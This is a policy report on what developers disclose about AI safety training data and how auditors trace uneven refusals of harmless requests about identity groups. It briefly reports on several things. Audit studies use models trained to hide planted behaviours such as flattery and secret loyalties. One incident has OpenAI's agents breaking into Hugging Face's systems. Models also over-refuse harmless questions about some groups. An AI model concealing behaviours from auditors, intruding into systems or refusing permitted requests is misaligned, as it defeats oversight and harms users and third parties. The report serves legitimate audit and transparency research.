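Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model they put on the EU market, including open models. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. All developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

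According to the notice, a summary should cover every stage "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning", so it should include safety data. The Commission also lists non-discrimination among its reasons for requiring summaries. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could use the summary to judge how diverse the data is, then correct for gaps.

Most of the template is too coarse to show what safety data a developer used. Developers report the total amount of text from all sources by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. NVIDIA would tick the top box for Nemotron 3 Nano's 25 trillion tokens whether it had used 4 million tokens of safety data, 4 billion or none.

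Developers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The training portion of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items. Even at a generous estimate of 1,000 tokens per item, it totals 87 million tokens, roughly 3,500 times less than the threshold. The developer could include it in a general description of its smaller datasets without naming it.

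Under the same threshold, a developer might have to disclose more when it retunes an existing model. If the new version needs its own summary, that summary only has to cover the data used to modify the original. If that data included 500 million tokens of public text, the threshold would fall to 15 million tokens and the developer would have to name WildGuardMix. Summaries of minor updates may therefore be the best place to find the names of safety datasets.

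Developers don't always write a separate summary for an update. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the types and quantities of data it describes apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. When further training makes a summary out of date, developers are supposed to update it at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is significant. But new safety data can change a model's refusals without changing any answer in the template, so a developer could conclude that no update is due.

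Developers have to disclose less about private data than about public data. If a developer has licensed datasets from rightsholders, it only has to confirm this and give the type of content, such as text or images. It must list other private datasets only if their use is publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. Examples that the developer paid people to write or label go under "other sources", with a narrative description. The developer doesn't have to publish the instructions it gave these workers or say where they live.

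#### Synthetic data and teacher models

The part on synthetic data is the most useful for investigating refusals, because it can identify the teacher model. It covers text that a developer generated with another model to train its own, explicitly including text used for alignment and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate the data, and link to that model's summary if there is one. It must also provide information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

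Developers don't have to report what share of their data is synthetic or what the synthetic data was for. They can also leave out models that only cleaned or enriched the data. They report synthetic text from a public dataset under public datasets, where they don't have to name the model that wrote it. A developer that trained on WildGuardMix wouldn't have to mention, for example, that GPT-4 wrote many of the requests.

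In the invented training example from earlier, the model refuses to write a joke about Mexican people always being late. The developer would have to name the teacher model that wrote the refusal, if that model is on the market. It probably wouldn't have to name the public collection that supplied the request, because of the 3% threshold. It probably wouldn't have to name the classifier that labeled the request harmful either, because labeling could count as enrichment. It is unclear whether changing Italians to Mexicans in the original joke would count as generating data or enriching it. The summary would not show that the example was about Mexicans.

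#### Identity groups and trade secrets

The template's closest item to identity groups is a box for other characteristics of the training data, such as "national/regional or demographic specificities". Developers need to fill it in only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A developer that has never counted the groups in its data doesn't have this information readily available, so the rule gives it no reason to start counting. The box also covers the training data as a whole, and readers would learn little about a few thousand refusal examples in the safety data from a sentence describing trillions of tokens of web text.

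The Commission kept the template general partly to protect trade secrets. It did not require the "exact mix and composition of data sources", and it wanted to keep confidential exactly how developers select data and train their models. That concern barely applies to a table of groups and outcomes.

Copyright holders get more help than people worried about discrimination. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. For domains below that cutoff, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular site's content. It makes no similar recommendation for people who ask whether the safety data pairs harmless questions about Muslims with refusals. Developers can still publish this information in the optional comment box in each part of the template.

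### What EU authorities can see

Developers also have to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, the documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points and their main characteristics. It must also explain how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and describe any methods used to detect identifiable biases. Open models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models.

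The duty to describe bias detection comes closest to providing what someone investigating uneven refusals would need, but it covers only methods, not results. A developer could describe how it searched its safety data for identity terms without reporting how often they appeared. An official who knew what to look for could ask for the counts, but the public would see neither the description nor the counts.

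The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that the Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of what they write in the form. Of the 13 companies in their study, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed.

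### Enforcement and late summaries

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce it only a year later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't comply may face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and request changes, but it doesn't check whether the developer used particular works.

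During the first year, the largest developers mostly ignored the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models had all gone on sale in the EU without a meaningful summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect. OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards.

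Several summaries appeared shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, both marked version 1. Developers are supposed to publish a summary by the time a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.2 had been available since December 2025. The prospect of fines seems the most likely reason for the timing. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, a day after the model's release, so Anthropic may have been following the normal schedule.

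Coverage is still incomplete. In *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven developers in mid-2026, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, but found none from Mistral or xAI that used the template. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin run the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists models that they believe need a summary but for which they couldn't find one, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A few of these may share a summary with another version, which the rules allow if the content is identical. Others may have summaries that are hard to find, because developers publish them in different places and there is no central register.

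### How well developers fill in the template

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade the summaries. They broke the template into 242 checks. For example, the field for a developer's name and contact details became two checks. Each check gets 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient, and more important checks carry more weight. The results go into a transparency score, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which covers whether readers can find and understand it.

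In January 2026, three researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, but they graded five from other developers. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the researchers work, later graded Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 and published the results in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
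| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.5% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's low score needs a caveat, because its document follows the template's structure but isn't labeled as the legally required summary. The document also lacks the part on user data, and its answer to one question about data sources is that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

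In the January assessment, one researcher graded each summary and a second checked the grades, and they recorded no disagreements. This process was cautious but not fully independent. Having two people grade separately would have better shown how subjective the grading is. Blankvoort and colleagues also asked four of the developers to discuss the findings. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote the paper, and it confirmed the problems they had identified.

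A developer can score highly by filling in the form well without revealing much about its data. Bria AI reported that it trained its model only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about licensed data, and the researchers ignored questions that didn't apply, so Bria scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight parts they graded. Hugging Face put information about the models that generated its synthetic data in the wrong field and scored 0% for usefulness in that part. A reader who wanted to test those models for uneven refusals would still learn more from Hugging Face's answer than from Bria's.

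In its summary, SpeakLeash uses the optional boxes to describe the regional and linguistic make-up of the data, which includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. This helps readers judge whether the model has seen text in those languages, but it doesn't show how often Silesians or Kashubians appear in requests the model learned to refuse.

The lab found that Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 named no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not list the models used to generate synthetic data. For synthetic and other data, the summary scored 51% on transparency and 41% on usefulness. The missing model names are the most serious gap for anyone studying refusals, because the template's only specific requirement for machine-written safety data is to name the model that generated it. Anthropic may have used only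 its own unreleased models, in which case it would have to provide information about them but not necessarily their names. The AI Office decides whether the summary complies with the law.

Small developers outperformed a large one. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that if they can complete the template, well-funded labs can too. That is convincing with regard to workload, but large developers face more copyright lawsuits, and Wan and colleagues note that ongoing litigation discourages companies from describing their data. Litigation better explains why developers say little about books and news articles than why they say little about which model wrote a set of refusals.

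### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to people in the state. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so safety data is included.

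Developers also have to state whether they used synthetic data generation. Explaining why they needed it is optional, and they don't have to disclose how much synthetic data they used or which model generated it. Nearly every developer described so far would answer yes, so the answer doesn't help readers tell one dataset from another.

A developer might even find grounds to say it did not use synthetic data generation, which the law defines as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits a paraphrased or translated request better than one that a model wrote from a policy without existing examples. The EU template avoids the problem by referring to the outputs of another AI model.

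Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to be taking the law seriously. Johnston noticed that Anthropic's disclosure had stylistic habits typical of its chatbot, Claude, such as extensive headings and bullet points with bold labels. Style is weak evidence that Claude wrote the disclosure, because people write that way too. A machine-written disclosure could also still be accurate. For readers judging the data, it matters more whether someone who knew the datasets checked the text.

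xAI went to court instead. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. The trade secret argument would be stronger against a law that required generation prompts or exact proportions. AB 2013 allows general ranges for the number of data points, and a developer can answer the question about synthetic data in one word.

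### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023, measures company disclosure more broadly. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main model. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

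Two parts of the index concern training data. The first, data acquisition, has 12 indicators covering where the data came from and who or what produced it. The second, data properties, has five, covering the data's size, languages and subjects, outsiders' access to it, and whether the company describes it well enough for others to reproduce it. The table converts the published percentages into points.

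| Company | Overall (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
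| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Only IBM definitely earned the points for giving outsiders access to the data and for describing it in enough detail to reproduce it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their single point in data properties for disclosing the amount of data. Writer earned that point too, and its second point could be for any of the other four indicators.

Three of the data acquisition indicators are especially relevant to safety tuning: the sources of synthetic data, its purpose, and the instructions given to people who write examples. IBM earned points for all three. Wan and colleagues report that only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data. That must be the one data acquisition point AI21 Labs missed, so AI21 Labs also earned all three. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of the three, and OpenAI earned at most one.

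Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the detailed scoring sheet for Claude 4, explains why Anthropic also earned no credit. The company treats the sources and purpose of its synthetic data as proprietary. It had published instructions for human workers in earlier research, but the scorers didn't count them because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them. That was sensible, because if workers were following newer instructions, an auditor who relied on the old ones could easily blame the wrong rule for an uneven refusal.

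#### What a high score leaves out

None of the 100 indicators covers which identity groups appear in the training data. The closest ones cover languages, subjects and the model's risks. For the risk indicator, IBM reported a discrimination score of 0.85 for one of its Granite models, on a scale where higher is better. This score combines all groups and measures the model's behavior rather than the contents of its training data.

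Safety datasets can also be too small for the index to cover. To earn the points for synthetic data, a company has to disclose its five largest sources by volume and their purpose. The same cutoff applies to public datasets and to new examples written by people. If a company has generated billions of tokens of mathematics and code, 4 million tokens of refusals are unlikely to be in the top five. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that it is open about its training data in general, but not that readers can find out how its safety data treats each group.

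Google gave a more specific reason for withholding information about its training data. It said someone could use the information for data poisoning, which means planting harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. The danger is real for scraped websites, since an attacker who knows which ones a developer uses can try to edit them. It hardly applies to disclosing a list of teacher models or a count of finished examples, because an outsider can't alter the models or the examples.

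#### Whether transparency really fell

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter, and left only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which finished below the average. All the companies in the 2024 edition had prepared their own reports, but in 2025 only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to do so. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, and those six scored about half as much on average as the seven. Some companies probably lost points because nobody inside the company supplied unpublished details.

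There was still some real decline. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies rated in both years, including Meta, from 60 to 31, and Mistral, from 55 to 18. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, which suggests that companies have a good deal of choice in how much they disclose.

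Wan and colleagues had matched some of their indicators to the template for the EU's public summaries, and they expected the summaries to raise scores in the next edition of the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, so it has no scores yet for what companies published around the start of enforcement.

### What system cards add

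System cards from the leading developers fill few of these gaps. In the Claude 4 card, which the index's scorers quote at length, Anthropic lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" and "data we generated internally at Anthropic". The second phrase doesn't specify whether employees or models generated the data. The scorers took it to mean synthetic data, which is plausible, but readers can't calculate the synthetic share from this description.

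The newer cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are no more specific. Neither would help a reader find out whether a refusal of a request about Mexicans came from a person, a policy or a teacher model.

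## What an outside auditor can establish with and without the data

Summaries and system cards contain so little about safety data that an outside auditor usually has to start from the model's behaviour. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 harmless requests about group A and the same 1,000 about group B. The model refuses 400 of the requests about A (40%) and 100 of those about B (10%). Chance can't explain a gap this large, so the auditor can report that the model treats the groups unequally. Explaining the gap is harder, because at least four causes could produce it:

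- The examples may be skewed, so that A appears mostly in attacks the model learned to refuse.
- The teacher model may have refused harmless requests about A and passed on the habit.
- The developer's written policy may rule out some subjects connected with A.
- A filter outside the model may block requests that mention A.

Skewed examples and a teacher's habit leave different traces in the data. If the examples are skewed, hardly any answered questions mention A, though every reply may be correct, whereas a teacher's habit makes some of the replies wrong.

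| Possible cause | What it predicts | What black-box tests can show | What the weights add | What the data or records add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed examples | Refusals follow A's name, especially in requests phrased like the attacks in the data | That the name triggers refusals, but not why | Whether the name alone pushes the model towards refusal internally | Counts of refused and answered requests about A |
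| Teacher's habit | The model refuses the same requests as its teacher | How closely their refusals match, if the auditor knows the teacher and can use it | Little | The teacher's name, and its refusals of harmless requests about A |
| Written policy | Refusals keep to certain subjects, however the user words the request | Whether refusals follow a consistent rule, but not whether anyone wrote it | Little | The text and date of the policy |
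| Outside filter | Refusals disappear when the filter is off | The filter's effect, if users can switch it off | The filter's effect, because the auditor can run the model alone | Why the filter makes the error, from its own training data |

A filter is the easiest cause to test when users can switch it off, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with Gemini's adjustable filters. Suppose the model refuses 310 requests about A and 90 about B with the filter off. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 22, so the filter accounts for 8 points and the model for the rest. An auditor who can neither switch off the filter nor run the weights can't make this calculation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list this problem among the limits of black-box audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

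To test whether the model picked up its refusal habit from its teacher, the auditor can send the teacher the same requests. Suppose the teacher refuses 250 of the 310 requests about A that the model refused. Any model may refuse some harmless requests because they resemble risky ones, so the auditor also needs an unrelated model for comparison. If that model refuses only 120 of the 310, the extra overlap suggests that the habit came from the teacher. But the model and its teacher could also overlap this much if both were trained on the same public dataset, and the auditor can't rule that out without a list of the datasets.

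A written policy is the hardest cause to identify from outside. The auditor could ask the model why it refused, but Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their reasoning, so a policy the model cites may not exist. Causes can also combine. For example, a policy may have led the teacher to refuse harmless requests about A, and those refusals may then have gone into the training data. Dated records could show that the policy came first.

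### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of access beyond black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. White-box access lets an auditor examine all the weights and internal activity and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

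In this report, "white-box access" doesn't include the training data. Anyone who downloads an open model can examine its weights but may not know which examples trained it to refuse. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, counts the training data as part of white-box access, so an auditor who is offered "white-box access" should ask whether it includes the data.

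The same paper gives a company that deploys someone else's model as a typical example of a grey-box investigator. Such a company has the system prompt and the logs, so it could check whether its own instructions caused the refusals. An outside regulator or incident-response team typically starts with black-box access and needs the model holder's cooperation to get more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside access to training data and internal test results is highly limited, and that developers decide how much to allow.

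### Evidence on what access is worth

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to sending requests did not. This suggests that deeper access can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed, because the successful team also had the weights.

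The game is only indirect evidence about uneven refusals. Its teams had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas an auditor who has measured a gap in refusals already knows the behaviour and is looking for its cause. That auditor can search the data more easily by starting with every example that names group A. But the cause may be harder to recognise, because an imbalance may consist of thousands of examples that each look normal, while a hidden objective may appear openly in a few documents.

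A larger test found less benefit from looking inside models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed only black-box access. That tool had another model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but one of them lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

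AuditBench didn't include a tool for searching training data, but it shows that an investigator can have useful evidence and still fail. The agent sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate relevant evidence from noise, or didn't turn what it found into a hypothesis. A person with 10,000 safety examples and no clear question could easily have the same problems.

Results from planted behaviours may not apply to accidental ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models in which other researchers had planted harmless quirks. One tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so its success depended partly on how much damage the planting had done. Wang and colleagues have since planted more realistic biases, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis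 in women, but these were also planted on purpose.

Goyal and colleagues ran the closest test to measuring a refusal gap. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated how differently each one treated two groups. For reasonably large auditing models, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Access to the classifiers' internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers attribute this to the gap being a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The same reasoning applies to refusal rates, even though these classifiers were tiny. An auditor who only wants to measure a gap should ask for more queries before the weights.

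Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, they did no better than chance, however many queries they used. Access to internal values raised the detection score by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not test access to training data, though they suggest it as an extension.

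### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box audits are insufficient. A model can receive so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault.

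*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that sampling can't efficiently cover all of a model's possible inputs, so the results depend on the auditor's technique. This is a serious problem when an auditor is looking for a rare and dangerous ability, or when there are groups, languages or kinds of request that nobody thought to test. It is less serious for refusal rates on everyday requests, which a few hundred well-chosen prompts can estimate quite precisely.

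Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. They argue that it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, because the outputs match how the system would behave in practice. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can still be too little for some purposes. Their argument is a good reason not to accept documents as a substitute for access to the model, because a developer could publish an impressive account of its data and still sell a model that refuses unevenly.

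### Substitutes for disclosure

When a developer won't share its data, researchers can try to learn about the data from the model or from other models. Four approaches have some promise, but none would reliably explain the gap between groups A and B.

#### Inferring proportions from the model

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They set the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70%, then tried to estimate it from text the models generated. For Llama-1, the average error was about 2.6 percentage points after training on whole conversations, but about 18 points after training on only the doctors' replies.

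The largest error was 36.5 points, from an estimate of about 66% for the dataset with 30% female patients. Before tuning, the model had produced female patients about 64% of the time, so the estimate mostly reflected the original model. A stronger method, which trains many comparison models on similar data, reduced the average error to about 8.5 points, but it requires detailed knowledge of how the developer trained the model. When the researchers used a different base model for the comparisons, errors for reply-only training reached about 20 points.

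The makeup of safety data would be even harder to estimate, because supervised tuning usually trains the model only on the replies, while the names of groups appear mainly in the requests. Huang and colleagues also tuned each model on a single dataset, whereas safety examples can be less than 1% of a tuning mix. Even a perfect estimate of how often a group is named would not distinguish attacks that were refused from questions that were answered.

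#### Recovering examples

Some open models can reproduce parts of their tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and found many that closely matched its training examples. Comparing meaning instead of exact wording revealed at least ten times as many matches. Another model reproduced some questions from its reinforcement learning data word for word.

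The model was more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier training, so an auditor who counted recovered examples would overcount repeated ones and could miss small groups completely. The method doesn't work directly on closed models, and the researchers could confirm their matches only because Ai2 had published the data.

#### Attributing behaviour to training examples

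Attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. The best-known kind, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if the developer removed an example and retrained the model. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three of these methods on small models. They trained one version of each model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. The sentences that the methods identified as influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

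For refusals, an influence score might therefore lead an auditor to examples that resemble a request about A in some other way, such as length or opening words. Simpler methods don't clearly solve the problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking examples by shared keywords outperforms more complex methods on some benchmarks but does worse on others.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) applied data attribution to refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers built a simple statistical model that predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's internal activity. Features that responded to stereotypes about protected groups, or to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, predicted compliance, which revealed a weakness in the model's safety. They then estimated how each of 200 tuning examples would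 affect the statistical model. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all the examples.

The statistical model was only a rough guide. On one set of harmful requests, it predicted refusals correctly 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The 200 examples came from public datasets that the researchers chose, so the experiment can't show which of Meta's examples caused the original weakness. Attribution helps someone who already has the training data, but it can't replace disclosure.

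#### Retraining a small model

An auditor can also train a small model on public safety data and see whether a similar gap appears, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with the Helpful and Harmless dataset. With proper controls, this can show that a certain imbalance can cause uneven refusals, but not that it caused them in a closed model, whose developer may have used different data. The small model's size also limits the comparison, since Brito and colleagues found wider gaps between groups in larger models.

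### The case for auditing behaviour alone

Some people would reasonably ask why an auditor needs to know the cause. When a model refuses to tell a Muslim user about Ramadan meals, the refusal harms that user whatever the dataset contains. Tests measure that harm directly, even when the developer discloses nothing. A regulator could, for example, limit the gap in refusal rates between groups to 5 percentage points and let the developer, who already has the data and knows the system best, work out how to meet the limit.

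An auditor with access to the data could also waste time compiling a long list of correlations without learning which one matters. A table with 41 groups, six outcomes and five sources has 1,230 cells, and some will look suspicious by chance. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading models nor human annotators could effectively spot the signals in training data that lead to unintended behaviour.

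This argument is persuasive when the question is whether a model is fair. A good test result should count for more than a well-balanced dataset, and a limit on measured gaps is easier to enforce than a rule about training examples. The objection about correlations is weaker when the audit starts from a measured gap, because the obvious first step is then to count refused and answered requests about A rather than search 1,230 cells for anything unusual. A reader would notice 380 refusals beside 20 answers, though some other signals are too subtle to see.

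### What is lost without disclosure

Even very good behavioural tests leave some practical questions open:

| What becomes difficult or impossible | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing between repairs | Adding answered questions about Muslims would help if the data has too few, but not if an outside filter blocks the word "Muslim". |
| Predicting results for untested groups | If the auditor knew that the data contained no harmless requests about Druze people, they would be an obvious group to test next. |
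| Telling a deliberate policy from an accident | A model that refuses jokes about Mexicans may be following a written rule or copying a teacher that nobody checked. |
| Checking that a fix addressed the cause | A developer could train the model to answer the 400 requests it refused and leave it refusing similar ones. |
| Tracing a fault across models that share data | If a public dataset pairs harmless questions about Islam with refusals, every model trained on it may have the same fault. |
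| Detecting that a test overlaps the training data | A model that trained on a test's harmless questions may answer them all and still refuse new ones. |

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* turned refusal triggers from the harmful training examples into 248 harmless requests. Training on these requests reduced false refusals more than training on about 22,000 general instructions did. An auditor without the harmful examples would have to guess the triggers from the model's behaviour.

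Predictions about untested groups will be less reliable because a model can learn to resist attacks on a group missing from its data. Brito and colleagues found this with Native Americans.

Overlap between training and test data is a risk for research on uneven refusals. A model whose training data includes WildGuardMix, for example, may have been trained on some of Khorramrouz and Levy's templates, with only the group changed. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Auditors can reduce the risk by writing new prompts and keeping them private, but they still can't tell whether overlap inflated older published results.

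### Access short of publication

A developer can let an auditor answer most of these questions without publishing its data. For example, the auditor can work at the developer's premises, on machines that don't allow copying. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also suggest borrowing from financial auditing, where contracts cover confidentiality and auditors must avoid conflicts of interest. They think a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk to trade secrets than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

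The value of an on-site audit depends on its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor of safety data working under similar terms might never see the relevant examples. The auditor should be able to choose groups and search terms after seeing the data, read examples at random, and publish the counts.

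Another option is for the auditor to run tests on the data without seeing it. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to a mock version of the model and data, write their tests on that, and submit them to run on the real version. To check for uneven refusals, the auditor could write a program that counts refused and answered requests for each of 41 groups. The developer would return 41 rows of numbers and no text. This protects the examples well, but the auditor can't read them to find mislabeled requests or attacks that imply a group without naming it. The program could also return a small random sample of examples for the auditor to read.

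A signed summary requires even less of the developer. A senior employee, or an independent firm that has examined the data, would sign a statement of the main counts and accept responsibility for errors. The signature provides little assurance unless a false statement has consequences, such as a fine or a claim for breach of contract. It also provides more assurance if the signer counted the examples than if they relied on a colleague's spreadsheet.

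Regulators can sometimes demand information that a developer wouldn't volunteer. EU authorities, for example, could ask for counts by identity group when they request a developer's technical documentation. Incident-reporting laws are less likely to help. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A pattern of refusing harmless questions about one religion would fall well outside that set.

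### Checking that a disclosure is true and complete

An auditor with private access can check a published table against a random sample. Suppose a developer reports that 12 of its 600 examples about Muslims pair a harmless request with a refusal. A random sample of 100 of those examples should contain about two such pairs. If the auditor finds nine, the table is almost certainly wrong, or the developer and auditor disagree about what counts as harmless. They should be able to settle which by reading the nine examples together. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could choose 100 unusually good examples.

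The auditor also needs to know that these are the examples the developer used. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, helps with this because changing a single character in the file produces a different code. If the developer gives the hash to an independent body before training, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered the file. The hash doesn't prove that the developer trained on the file, so the auditor also needs records that connect the file to a particular training run.

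Chang and Zhu say such records should link the source to the training example, the example to a fixed list of the data, that list to the training run, and the run to the behaviour. In their audit of synthetic speech, they could confirm that two training runs had used the same 182 examples. They warn that nobody can restore a missing link by analyzing the model later. If an example is labelled "Teacher T", Teacher T may have written it, or someone may have added the label afterwards. The example would look the same either way, so the developer has to record which happened.

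Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. The best evidence is probably the training log, which the auditor can compare with the disclosure. If a developer lists 10,000 examples and reports using each one twice, the log should show 20,000 uses. If it shows 26,000, then 6,000 are unaccounted for. The auditor can also compare the list of sources with invoices from data suppliers and interview the engineers who assembled the data.

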